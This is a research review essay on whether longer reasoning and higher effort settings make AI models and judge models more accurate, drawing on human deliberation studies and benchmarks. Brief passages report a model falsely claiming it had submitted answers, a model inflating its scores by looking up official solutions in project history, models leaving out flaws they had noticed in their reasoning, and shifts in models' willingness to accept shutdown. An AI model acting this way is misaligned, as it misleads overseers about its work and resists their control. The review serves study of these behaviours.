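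Good forecasters also tend to revise their probabilities often and by small amounts. *Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov et al., 2020) found this pattern among the most accurate participants in a large forecasting tournament, while weaker forecasters tended to stick to their first view or make rare, large changes. Much of this updating responds to news, so the finding is a good argument for letting a model search for information and revise, but a weaker one for having it reason longer about what it already has.

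### The same tasks given to models

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) asked whether reasoning also makes models do worse on tasks where deliberation makes people do worse. They accept that deliberation often helps people, for instance on questions that provoke a wrong intuitive answer. They chose six kinds of task where psychologists had reported that it harms performance, wrote many more examples of each, and compared models' direct answers with their answers under chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a model to reason step by step before it answers.

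Three models did all six tasks both ways. The table gives the scores of one of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and summarizes how reasoning changed the results of the other models:

| Task | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, reasoning first | Other models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decide whether a string of letters fits an artificial grammar (chance: 50%) | 87.5% | 64.4% | Six lost 2 to 9 points; Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not |
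| Find the same person among five similar faces (chance: 20%) | 64.0% | 51.2% | All five lost 2 to 14 points |
| Learn labels for ten vehicles when the obvious rule has exceptions | 2.9 passes | 12.5 passes | Both needed more than twice as many passes |
| Decide whether two statements are inconsistent (chance: 50%) | 53.2% | 93.9% | From a gain of 26 points to a loss of 5 |
| Judge the water level at which two tilted cups would spill together | 38% | 40% | No significant change |
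| Choose the best of four apartments, when one is clearly better | 80% | 87% | Two Claude models gained 12 to 14 points; Llama 3.1 70B often failed to answer |

The statements row uses the largest of three question sets. The paper's most quoted figure, a drop of 36.3 points on the grammar task, compares two different models. OpenAI's o1-preview, whose reasoning the experimenters couldn't turn off, scored 57.7% on a subset of the problems, and GPT-4o answering directly scored 94.0%. GPT-4o lost 23 points when it reasoned, which is a better measure of the effect of reasoning.

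On three tasks, reasoning in words affected the models differently from people. Liu and colleagues think the models improved on inconsistent statements because they could draw on formal logic that the human participants had not studied. On the tilted cups, people do better when they imagine the movement than when they reason in words, but a model probably has no such sense of movement for verbal reasoning to disrupt. On the apartment task, the models could reread every fact and add up the advantages, whereas people had to rely on memory.

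A simpler explanation for this result is that the models may not have differed from people. The apartment task is adapted from one of Dijksterhuis's experiments, and the larger studies found no reliable harm from deliberation in people.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and only o1-preview was trained to reason at length, so the sizes of the drops are weak evidence about current systems. Research from 2026 found mixed effects on related tasks. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extended thinking helped models work out what a speaker meant but hurt on some questions about everyday physics and trick wording, where the first answer was sometimes right. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that longer reasoning was associated with more failures on questions about what other people believe. Limiting reasoning tokens reduced these failures,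 which suggests that length caused some of them, though hard questions may also have led to both longer reasoning and more failures. The models also tended to work backwards from the answer options and justify one of them.

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the grammar result to social bias. Tests of implicit bias may depend on the same kind of statistical association as artificial grammars, so reasoning might weaken both grammar learning and measured bias. Reasoning did reduce bias in some cases, but the experiments also found important limits to the theory. If reasoning does make a model rely less on learned associations, that could hurt its judgment when the associations are informative and help when they are prejudices.

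### Why a shared failure need not have a shared cause

Liu and colleagues use the human results as a guide to where reasoning might fail in models, without claiming that models and people think alike. The results work well as a guide. The researchers drew 50 comparisons at random, 100,000 times, from 378 earlier tests of models with and without reasoning. No draw had an average loss from reasoning as large as the average across their six tasks.

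The vehicle task gives the best reason to suspect that people and models fail for the same reason, because their mistakes match as well as their scores. One feature of each vehicle predicted its label 80% of the time, while the licence plate identified it exactly. People who try to explain the labels tend to look for a general rule and mislabel the exceptions. When GPT-4o reasoned, its accuracy stalled at about 80%, which is what the rule would achieve. But reasoning did as well as direct answering once Liu and colleagues told the models to match licence plates. The harm came from the models' default strategy, which different training could change.

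The case is much weaker for faces. The human effect is about four times as large when the description comes just before the line-up, and it may partly reflect reluctance to choose. The models saw the candidates without a delay after the first photograph, so they had no equivalent of a witness's fading memory. Perhaps people and models both lose detail when they put a face into words. One test would be to change how easily the faces can be described and check whether the human and model effects shrink together.

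Deliberation can harm judgments of tastes, faces and artificial grammars, which all involve distinctions that people can make but struggle to put into words. That shared feature may be the most useful clue to how deliberation affects judgment on open questions. Arguments are already in words, and Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which verbal overshadowing did not extend to spoken statements or logical problems. It is therefore unlikely to impair a model's search for a hidden "ought" in a premise. Choosing between two competent research proposals is more like the jam study, since a good first impression may combine many small cues, and a written list of pros and cons can give too much weight to those that are easiest to state.

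## Experiments with known answers: where longer reasoning hurts

In the best-known experiments on longer reasoning that use questions with known answers, Gema and colleagues built simple tasks on which reasoning models do worse the longer they reason. They tested nine models from 2025: three Claude models from Anthropic, three o-series models from OpenAI, and three models with downloadable weights, including DeepSeek R1.

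### Requested length and natural length

The experiments varied the length of reasoning in two ways. The first was to request a certain amount of reasoning. The prompt gave the model a budget of, say, 1,024 or 4,096 reasoning tokens and told it in capital letters to use them all, while OpenAI's models ran at their low, medium and high reasoning settings. Models followed these requests only loosely, so Gema and colleagues plotted accuracy against the average number of tokens a model generated under each budget.

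The second way was to let the model decide how long to reason. Each model answered every question five times with no mention of a budget. The researchers ranked the five attempts at each question from shortest to longest, then compared the accuracy of all the shortest attempts with that of all the second-shortest, and so on. This controls for difficulty, because every rank contains one attempt at each question. Models reason longer on hard questions and also get more of them wrong, so pooling all the answers would make long reasoning look harmful even if it had no effect.

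As in the GPQA comparison by Hägele and colleagues, ranking can't rule out that an attempt runs on because it has already gone wrong. Only the requested budgets test what happens when somebody makes a model reason more. The table counts how many of the nine models got better or worse with longer reasoning under each method:

| Task | When the prompt asked for more reasoning | When the model reasoned longer by itself |
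| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting, with mathematical distractors | 3 worse, 3 better, 3 flat | 7 worse, 2 flat |
| Counting, with code as a distractor | 3 worse, 3 better, 3 flat or noisy | 2 worse, 7 flat or noisy |
| Predicting grades, no examples | 4 worse, 1 better, 4 noisy | 2 worse, 7 flat or noisy |
| Predicting grades, with examples | 1 worse, 8 flat | 1 worse, 8 flat |
| Logic puzzles | 4 better, 5 noisy | 9 worse |

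### Counting with distractors

The counting questions are trivial. The prompt says you have an apple and an orange, adds one to five irrelevant items, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. The irrelevant items are statements about probabilities in one version and snippets of Python code in the other.

With the mathematical distractors, Claude Opus 4 was right nearly 100% of the time when it barely reasoned and 85% to 90% of the time when it reasoned at length. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell the most. With five distractors and no requested budget, it dropped from 70% on the model's shortest attempts to 30% on its longest. With the code snippets, Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80%, but OpenAI's models did better on that version when they reasoned more.

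In the reasoning traces, models often considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractors, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt. Gema and colleagues suspected that the mathematical wording also misled the models about how hard the question was. They tested this by disguising trivial questions as famous paradoxes. One gives the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models noted the resemblance to the birthday paradox and tried to solve that instead. OpenAI's o3 did better when extra distractors made the paradox harder to recognize. The same habit could mislead a model that judges arguments, since many new arguments differ from a well-known one in only a single premise.

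### Predicting grades

The task closest to ordinary judgment used real data on 500 students. For each student, the model received facts such as study hours, sleep hours and stress level, and had to predict a grade between 0 and 10. Study hours had a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades, while several of the other facts had little or no relation to them.

When Claude Opus 4 answered without reasoning, its predictions followed study hours fairly closely. As its reasoning budget grew, its predictions followed study hours less closely and sleep and stress more closely, and its errors increased. One possible explanation, suggested by the jam study, is that sleep gained too much weight because it is easy to write convincingly about how poor sleep affects exam results.

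The effect varied by model. Requests for more reasoning also hurt Claude Sonnet 3.7, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, but Qwen3-32B improved, and the other four models showed no clear trend. When models chose their own reasoning length, only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly got worse.

When the prompt included eight or sixteen other students with their actual grades, the decline disappeared in every model except o3-mini, and Opus 4's predictions stayed closely tied to study hours at every reasoning budget. The traces suggest that the examples helped because models looked for the most similar student among them and started from that student's grade.

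The examples gave the models evidence of how much each factor matters, which they had lacked. A funder could similarly show a model past proposals and how well they turned out. But many open questions have no such record. The examples would then need stand-in labels, such as a panel's scores, and the model's reasoning would stay close to whatever the panel had rewarded.

### Logic puzzles

The last task used 200 "zebra" puzzles, in which a list of clues determines who lives where, does which job and so on. Even the largest puzzles take only about 6,400 tokens to solve by direct deduction, well within the models' limits.

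Here the two methods gave opposite results. All nine models were less accurate on their longer attempts, yet none clearly got worse when the prompt asked for more reasoning, and four improved. Gema and colleagues compared the shortest and longest traces and found that the short ones worked through the clues in order, while the long ones tried one hypothesis after another and kept doubting sound deductions. They think a stated budget may discourage this. Attempts may also have run long mainly because they had already gone wrong, which would explain why longer attempts were less accurate even though larger budgets did no clear harm.

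Gema and colleagues also asked some questions that had no correct answer, including whether the model would mind if its developers switched it off. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the answer that accepted being switched off 47% of the time, down from 60%. The rate for OpenAI's o3 rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and most results on the other questions of this type were flat or noisy. So longer reasoning can change a verdict that nobody can check, and the direction depends on the model.

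### What the tasks can and can't establish

The researchers say they designed these tasks to make models fail, and they report that accuracy held up with longer reasoning on four standard sets of arithmetic problems. One of those sets also contains irrelevant information, so distractors don't always cause a decline. Longer reasoning also did little harm on an older collection of tasks known to cause errors in larger models. The experiments establish that longer reasoning can lead a model to abandon a right answer, but not how often this happens on questions that nobody designed to make it fail.

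Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tried the five-attempt ranking on existing tests, with and without added distractors (random documents, unrelated chat histories or passages written to resemble the question). Longer attempts were consistently less accurate with distractors, but the results were mixed without them. This supports the idea that misleading material is an important part of why longer reasoning hurts. However, the study replicates the earlier result on new questions more than on new models, since Lee and colleagues also tested models from 2025. Ranking attempts also has the same weakness here as in the logic puzzles.

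Many open questions come with misleading material. A research proposal contains details that have no bearing on its merit, and a bad critique is often bad because it focuses on something irrelevant. The arithmetic sets lack this kind of material, so good results on them may not carry over to verdicts on proposals and critiques.

### Length or content?

Ballon, Algaba and Ginis (2025), in *The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models*, show that a correlation between length and error can mislead. They gave OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems. After they controlled for difficulty and subject, each additional 1,000 reasoning tokens was associated with a drop in accuracy of 3.16% for o1-mini, 1.96% for o3-mini at medium effort and 0.81% for o3-mini at high effort. Yet raising o3-mini's effort from medium to high, which more than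 doubled the length of its reasoning, increased its accuracy by about 4 points.

Ballon and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline. Models may reason more on problems they can't solve, or each extra step may add another chance of error. If extra steps were the main cause, doubling the reasoning on every problem should have hurt, but it helped. The explanation that models reason more on problems they can't solve fits better, although the effort setting may affect other things besides length.

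Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, held the reasoning itself nearly constant. They sampled each of 25 models many times on the same question, then looked for pairs of attempts that followed the same plan but differed in length by a factor of at least 1.5. For a small Qwen3 model, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.25 across ordinary samples, but the relation nearly disappeared in the matched pairs. Across thirteen independently trained reasoning models, the longer attempt in a pair was only half a percentage point less accurate than the shorter one on the MATH-500 problems.

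Longer attempts had an edge of about 2 points in one family of DeepSeek models. To find out why, Wang and Reid used a model to label the purpose of the extra text, without telling it which attempt was right. Checking, such as substituting an answer back into the problem, was more common in the extra text when the longer attempt was right than when the shorter one was, but restating and elaborating were not. In a separate experiment, they found that padding short reasoning with fluent but irrelevant text gave none of the benefit of fuller reasoning.

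The matched pairs show that padding is nearly harmless on mathematics. This may not hold for less formal questions. On a set of common-sense questions, wordier reasoning lowered accuracy in two of the four model families that Wang and Reid tried. Because the plans are matched, the pairs also exclude cases where deliberation leads a model to abandon a bad plan or a good one, which is when it can help or harm most.

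Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, let OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models finish reasoning at low or medium effort, then cut off their high-effort reasoning on the same question at the same length. Answers from the completed reasoning were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate. Most of this early advantage arose because the lower-effort runs had finished and the high-effort ones had not, rather than because lower effort produced better reasoning token for token. When neither had finished, the differences were small and went both ways, and high effort could reach higher accuracy if allowed to finish.

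Their experiments also confirm that the content of a trace matters. Qwen3-14B scored 50.4% without reasoning on a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, 60% when stopped after 512 tokens and 76.6% when stopped after 8,192. Replacing its trace with one from a different question lowered its accuracy by nearly 18 points. When stopped early, the model often gave wrong answers a high probability, so its confidence was a poor guide to whether it needed to reason for longer.

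In *Breaking the Illusion of Reasoning in Polish LLMs*, Pihulski, Langner and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on four versions of the same worked solutions. Training on the full versions raised its average score from 49.4% to 54%, while summaries, versions about twice as long and versions in baby talk each lowered it to below 40%. Pihulski and colleagues conclude that quality matters more than quantity. However, the experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because another model had paraphrased all three unsuccessful versions but not the successful one, and the paraphrasing itself may have caused some of the drop.

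### Models of 2026

The most striking evidence from newer models, however, suggests that longer reasoning can hurt. Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026), in *SciResearch-Eval*, gave AI agents measurements from a heated plate and a simulator of how heat moves through it. The agent can run four more experiments and must then report three properties of the material, each with a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value. In the hardest tasks, the simulator leaves out some real physics, such as a glued joint inside the plate. Its best fit still matches the data closely but gives the wrong values for the properties. Weston and colleagues know the right values exactly because the "real" plate is a more detailed simulation.

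At its default effort, Claude Opus 5.5 generated about 3,500 tokens per task, and its ranges contained the true value 62% of the time. At the second-highest setting, it generated about 47,000 tokens, and its ranges contained the true value 97% of the time. Weston and colleagues scored each range by its width plus forty times the distance by which it missed, both on a logarithmic scale. Opus's score became 28 times better, so the improvement didn't come only from wider ranges. More reasoning also helped Opus identify the missing physics, which it did in 35% of runs at default effort and 92% at the higher setting. Telling models at default effort to widen their ranges had no effect.

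This is nearly the reverse of the grades task. In both tasks the model has a plausible but misleading guide, and here longer reasoning led Opus away from it. Opus improved mainly by working out which of its existing measurements it could trust. An agent can also gather new evidence, so part of the gain could have come from better experiments, but at maximum effort, where it did about as well, Opus still rarely ran the gentle heating experiments that make the faulty simulator accurate. Getting better at weighing existing measurements should also help a model judge an argument or a proposal on fixed evidence.

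Several other models improved little or not at all with more reasoning. Google's Gemma 4 wrote ten times as much with reasoning switched on and did no better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Muse Glimmer 30B didn't detectably improve either, but they are a weaker test because they wrote only 1.5 and 1.3 times as much. Qwen3.8-27B generated about 70,000 tokens per task by default, and its ranges were right only 38% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 94% with 3,300 tokens. Weston and colleagues conclude that some models need the length, but that length isn't itself the skill.

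Extra effort can also stop improving scores. Claude Fable 5.2 rose from 80% at low effort to 99% at its default, then scored slightly worse at maximum effort. Nearly all its maximum-effort runs used up the experiment's token allowance, so they don't show how it would have scored with unlimited reasoning. Opus hit the same limit and submitted no answer in 33 of 198 maximum-effort runs. In 16 of those 33, it wrote that it had submitted one.

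Other tests from 2026 have found similar differences between models. *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business data, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 improved at every step from low effort (32.6%) to extra-high (59.5%), as did GPT-6 Astra (33.3% to 51.8%). Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max improved from low to medium, then fell by one or two points at high. Some of Qwen's runs at higher effort ran out of space in the context window before finishing.

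In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, higher effort raised the accuracy of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74% and lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8%. Sol's accuracy rose from 40% to 100% on driven pendulums but fell from 70% to 50% on a device that shows stress in a material. With ten trials of each, that fall is a difference of two trials.

These tests still involve physics or data analysis. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tests something closer to interpretation, which is identifying the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. Raising the reasoning effort from low to extra-high increased Claude Opus 4.8's score only from 93.7% to 94.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 0.3 points between low and high. Scores this high leave little room for improvement, and some of the remaining errors may be in the labels rather than the models' answers.

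### Web research and organizing information

FutureSearch's *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* compares effort settings on more than 150 web research tasks, which require finding information as well as reasoning, such as locating a dataset or verifying a fact. GPT-5 scored 49.6% at low effort, 48.6% at medium and 48.1% at high. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 49.9% at low to 47.9% at high, and Claude 4.5 Opus stayed level at about 55%. Only Claude 4.6 Opus improved, from 53.1% to 55.0%. Higher effort cost more in every case.

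FutureSearch sells this kind of research and chooses its default settings for accuracy per dollar, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. It also describes GPT-5's decline as 3 points, but its figures show 1.5. The larger problem is that differences of one or two points could easily be chance. If each task counted as right or wrong, a score near 50% on 150 tasks would have a standard error of about 4 points, though running the same tasks at each setting makes the comparison more precise than that. The results are better evidence that extra effort made little difference than that it did harm.

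FutureSearch suggests that models at higher effort second-guess good findings and pursue marginal sources, and that reasoning can't help much when the difficulty is finding information. The last point is plausible, and a visual test called *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) offers a parallel. Going from no reasoning to extra-high effort multiplied GPT-5.5's cost per question nearly a hundredfold but raised its accuracy only from 2.4% to 10.6%, because the model wasn't picking out the relevant details of the picture. Forecasting with search likewise requires both finding the relevant information and reasoning about it.

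Organizing information requires more judgment, because a set of notes can be arranged in several sensible ways. In *InfoOrgBench*, Ou, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked agents to sort scattered records into folders and scored how well the result matched the original arrangement. GPT-5.6 Terra's average score was 1.0 point lower at high effort than at medium, but the 95% confidence interval for the change, −3.0 to +0.7, includes zero. This is a weak test of longer reasoning, because they compared the settings on only one system and high effort generated only 12% more tokens. By comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 made most of its gain in the laboratory task when its output grew about ninefold.

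Two identical runs of GPT-5.6 Terra differed by 5.9 points on a typical task. A majority vote over three runs raised the average by only half a point. Choosing the best of the three by checking them against the original arrangement would have raised it by 4.5 points, so the runs often included a better answer than the vote produced.

Random variation of this size also makes it hard to tell whether more effort made a particular answer worse. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models at several effort settings. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra-high effort on 89 tasks in a computer terminal, it solved five that it had failed and failed eight that it had solved, so its total fell from 76 to 73. In a follow-up with repeated runs, reversals like these happened about as often as chance alone would produce.

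Sun and colleagues also found that some of the gains came from a more thorough search for the official solution rather than from better reasoning. In a programming test, the files given to the model included the project's history, which sometimes contained that solution. GPT-5.6 Sol opened it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Longer reasoning can't improve verdicts in this way on questions that have no answer to find.

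They advise starting at the lowest effort and raising it only when an answer fails a check. Across all their models and tests, this approach did at least as well as always using the highest setting. Without a check, someone has to choose the effort in advance, and the models couldn't reliably predict from a task's description how much effort it needed.

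## Labelled comparisons: reasoning in judge and critic models

Developers rely on judge models to rate other models' work, so researchers have tested many of these judges with reasoning switched on and off. In the usual test, a judge picks the better of two answers to a question. Its score is the percentage of its choices that match the label, so guessing would score 50%.

Only some of the labels record which answer is correct. Each of the 620 pairs in JudgeBench has one right answer and one wrong answer, to questions from mathematics and programming contests, reasoning problems and college-level knowledge tests. RewardBench, a larger set, has similar pairs for mathematics and code. It also has pairs of chatbot replies, where the label records a preference, and safety pairs, where the label depends on which requests a model ought to refuse. Preference labels are closer to verdicts on open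 questions, but a judge can match them simply by sharing the labellers' tastes.

### The same judge with and without reasoning

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on these two sets and on RewardBench's successor. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding. On safety and knowledge questions it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. Overall accuracy rose from 70.0% to 78.4% for the smallest judge, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the middle one and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the largest. With reasoning on, the smallest judge used about 19 times as many tokens, and the other two about six times as many. Even with reasoning off, the judges wrote a short explanation before choosing, so the study compared brief reasoning with longer reasoning.

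One example involves counting the factors of 7 in the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. Without reasoning, the judge preferred the answer with the more detailed explanation, although that answer had miscounted the contribution of 49. With reasoning, it counted the factors itself (seven multiples of 7, plus one more factor from 49) and chose the other answer. In a medical example, reasoning led the judge from the right answer to the wrong one. But the judge without reasoning had picked the right answer partly because it was more detailed, so it may have been right by luck.

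The medical question, like the other knowledge questions in JudgeBench, also had a checkable answer. So a checkable answer isn't enough for reasoning to help; the judge must also be able to work out the answer from what it knows.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, give a fuller breakdown for three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench. They showed every pair in both orders, so a judge couldn't gain by favouring one position. The table gives accuracy without and then with reasoning, and how much computation reasoning took in the largest model, compared with a direct verdict:

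| Category | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | Computation (4 billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics and code | 51.5% → 70.3% | 65.8% → 86.9% | 77.1% → 96.1% | 2.5 times |
| Chat | 64.0% → 83.0% | 86.5% → 93.0% | 95.1% → 96.1% | 1.5 times |
| Chat Hard | 44.5% → 46.6% | 46.6% → 60.1% | 60.1% → 78.8% | 1.9 times |
| Safety | 47.8% → 48.1% | 71.6% → 71.7% | 84.2% → 87.7% | 1.5 times |

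In Jayarao and colleagues' figures, mathematics and code gain more than Chat Hard at every size, although they write that the gap is consistently largest on Chat Hard. Still, the 19-point gain on Chat Hard is too large to dismiss as a side effect of training on mathematics. The category contains subtle comparisons, such as between a correct answer and a more stylish one. A judge can often settle these by checking whether each answer does what the user asked, which is easier to work out than whether a research plan is worth funding.

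In the table, the benefit of reasoning shrinks with model size on ordinary chat, where the largest model was already right 95% of the time without reasoning. It grows with model size on Chat Hard, because the smallest model couldn't do the comparison even with reasoning. Reasoning seems to help most when a judge can do a check only by working through it. Zhang and colleagues found less room for improvement in larger judges, but their largest model is small by current standards.

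On safety, a written rubric helped far more than reasoning did. It raised the largest model to 95.3% and the middle one to 84.5%, but didn't help the smallest. The safety labels follow a policy, and a judge can't deduce a policy it hasn't been given. The same would apply to a funder's priorities.

### Is it only noise reduction?

Jayarao and colleagues also tried combining three direct verdicts instead of reasoning, which took three times the computation of a single verdict and raised the largest model's accuracy by less than two points in every category. Reasoning took less computation than that and raised accuracy by 19 points in two categories. If single direct verdicts had been wrong mainly because of random variation, combining three should have raised accuracy more, so the reasoning judge was probably working out something that the direct verdicts missed.

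Reasoning also made the largest judge less sensitive to irrelevant changes. It kept its verdict 91.3% of the time when the order of the answers was swapped, compared with 83.4% without reasoning. When another model padded the worse answer, consistency was 83.5% with reasoning and 73.9% without. This is evidence against the worry that longer reasoning leads judges to favour whatever sounds impressive. But on Chat Hard, telling the judge an answer's author (ChatGPT, say, or a human expert) changed its verdict slightly more often when it reasoned.

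Reasoning sometimes makes verdicts worse, so a judge that reasoned only where it helps could beat one that always reasons. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the text of each pair whether reasoning would help. With two Llama-based judges, this reached 80.9% accuracy using 2.9 times the compute of never reasoning, while always reasoning reached 79.9% using 4.1 times the compute. But training the network took 40,000 labelled pairs, and nobody has such labels for open questions. When the researchers prompted the Qwen3 judges to classify whether a pair needed reasoning, the answer was yes more than 99% of the time.

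### Judging with the answer in hand

One study seems to contradict the pattern in mathematics. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had small models mark other models' answers as right or wrong, with a limit of either 10 or 8,192 tokens. Of the 13 judges tested with both limits, eight were more accurate on mathematics with the short one. On common-sense and other general questions, eight were more accurate with the long one. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 71.4% to 94.6% on a test of what pronouns refer to.

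The difference is that these judges could see the correct answer. Marking mathematics then mostly means comparing two numbers, and a judge that keeps reasoning can end up rejecting an answer that matches. The short prompt also told judges to look only at the final answer, which is all the scoring checked, so some of its advantage may come from that instruction. Within the Qwen3 family, the benefit of reasoning fell steadily with size, from a gain of 8.5 points in the smallest model to a loss of 1.6 points in the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. That trend is weak evidence about open questions, where a judge has no correct answer to compare against.

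Laddha and colleagues also asked their judges for scores from 1 to 5. They conclude that reasoning models excel at this kind of open-ended rating, citing a comparison between Microsoft's Phi-4 and a version of it trained to reason. On 80 chatbot conversations, the reasoning version's scores had a rank correlation of 0.57 with reference scores from two larger models, against 0.21 for the original. On 1,600 summaries that people had rated, the original did slightly better (0.52 against 0.48). The reasoning version may judge conversations better, or it may only judge them more as other models do.

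Reasoning didn't always protect these judges from pressure, either. An instruction to be strict lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by about 1 point when it answered quickly and by 12 points when it reasoned, apparently because its reasoning cast doubt on correct answers. But Qwen3-4B was steadier under such instructions when it reasoned.

### Finding flaws

A judge can pick the better answer without being able to describe what is wrong with the other one. OpenAI researchers studied critique in two papers that predate reasoning models. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues trained models to criticize summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. The models also appeared able to detect some flaws that their critiques left out. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues trained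 a critic on code with deliberately inserted bugs. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that weren't there.

A critic therefore needs two scores, one for the share of real flaws it finds and one for the share of sound work it wrongly flags. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), missing steps in an argument were harder for models to detect than contradictions or invented facts. The models caught 31% of the omissions with a generic prompt and 79% with a prompt that listed types of error, and wrongly flagged 20% of sound arguments in both cases. A prompt aimed at omissions raised detection to 90%, but the models then flagged half of the sound arguments. If 20 out of 100 arguments are missing a step, switching from the second prompt to the third catches about two more of them and raises false alarms from 16 to 40.

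When a critic model appears to find a flaw in reasoning, it is sometimes only comparing conclusions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) separates faulty reasoning that ends in a wrong answer from faulty reasoning that ends in a right one. When the final answer is right, a critic can only find the error by checking the reasoning. In these cases, giving eight models the certified correct answer did not detectably help them. Their average detection rate changed by −8 points (95% confidence interval −20 to +3). When the conclusion revealed the error, a much smaller model did nearly as well as a frontier one. Critics of philosophical arguments face the harder task of checking the reasoning itself, because nobody can certify the conclusion and a bad argument may well have a true one.

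The cleanest test of reasoning effort comes from law. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave models a legal passage together with the text it cited, and asked whether the text supported the claim. In the hardest cases, Verma had changed only the page number, so the text came from the right case and often discussed the right topic. Here is how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did on those cases without reasoning and at high effort:

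| | Bad page references caught | Valid citations wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Court opinions, no reasoning | 48.5% | 15.6% |
| Court opinions, high effort | 59.8% | 13.1% |
| Legal briefs, no reasoning | 64.0% | 14.6% |
| Legal briefs, high effort | 82.0% | 14.4% |

With reasoning, GPT-5.4 caught more errors without raising more false alarms, so it got better at telling errors from valid citations rather than just flagging more citations. The older GPT-4o caught about as many of the errors in court opinions (60.6%) but wrongly flagged 34.9% of the valid citations. Telling models to check the cited page for support also caught more errors, but it raised more false alarms.

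Judging whether a page supports a claim is quite close to judging whether a premise supports a conclusion, so this result is better evidence about open questions than most results on judging. But it covers only one model at two settings, and the errors are artificial. Three legal analysts agreed with the intended labels 84% to 88% of the time on a small sample, so some of the "errors" may not be errors. Even at high effort, GPT-5.4 missed 40% of the bad page references in court opinions. When models missed one, they had usually accepted the page because it was on the right topic.

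A model can also find a flaw and then fail to report it. *RPCBench* (2026) tests whether models notice false premises in requests for recommendations. In 6,625 of 31,172 responses from seven reasoning models, the model identified the faulty premise in its reasoning but left it out of the final answer. The gap was larger when the reasoning was longer. From the shortest to the longest reasoning, the estimated share of traces that identified the premise rose from 58% to 90%, while the share of final answers that did so rose only from 55% to 60%. The models chose their own reasoning lengths, so the requests that led to long reasoning may have differed in other ways. A longer trace also has more chances to mention any given premise. Still, scoring only the final verdict may underrate the reasoning that led to it.

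How critics use the extra text also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) had critics review another model's solutions to visual puzzles and programming problems. With every combination of models, critics endorsed wrong solutions more often than they invented objections to right ones. In 95% to 100% of the reviews that reached the correct verdict, the critic had redone the work itself. On the puzzles, judges who accepted a wrong solution had usually adopted its proposed rule and rerun the solution's worked examples, without trying the rule on the case that would have shown it was wrong. A judge can therefore reason at length without testing the claim.

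### Questions on which people disagree

Well-informed people disagree on many open questions, so a good judge should be able to estimate how opinion is divided as well as identify the most common view. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used short texts that 100 people had each labelled, for example by saying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It compared the probabilities that seven open reasoning models gave to the possible answers before and after reasoning.

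Reasoning moved the model's probabilities closer to the spread of the human answers in 19 of 21 comparisons, though usually not by much. Accuracy, meaning agreement with the most common human answer, rose for every model on two of the three sets of texts but fell for five of the seven models on the third.

Chen and colleagues then gave each model the other models' reasoning traces. On the set with mixed results, the choice of trace explained 99.5% of the variation in accuracy but only 9% of the variation in how well the models' probabilities matched the spread of human answers. Which model received the trace explained 83% of the variation in that match. The researchers conclude that reasoning determines a model's top answer but has little effect on how the model divides its probability among the alternatives.

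Much of the first figure probably reflects models copying the answer at the end of the trace. Traces usually end with a conclusion, and the trace's share of the variation rose from 65% to 99.5% when the models received the last tenth of the text.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models to predict what share of people would, for example, call a post hateful or prefer one chatbot reply to another. On the items that divided people most, ordinary chat models predicted the split better when they first reasoned step by step. DeepSeek models trained on checkable answers beat their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of matched comparisons on these items, and making them reason for longer did not significantly help.

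For the divided pairs of chatbot replies, with no examples in the prompt, the ordinary models' predictions were off by an average of 27 percentage points when they answered directly and 20 when they reasoned. The DeepSeek reasoning models were off by 24. All of these results are poor, since a model that always answered 50% would never have been off by more than 17 points. That is because the researchers had picked items on which opinion was split between evenly and two to one. The models weren't told how the items had been chosen, but their predictions clearly overstated how much people agreed.

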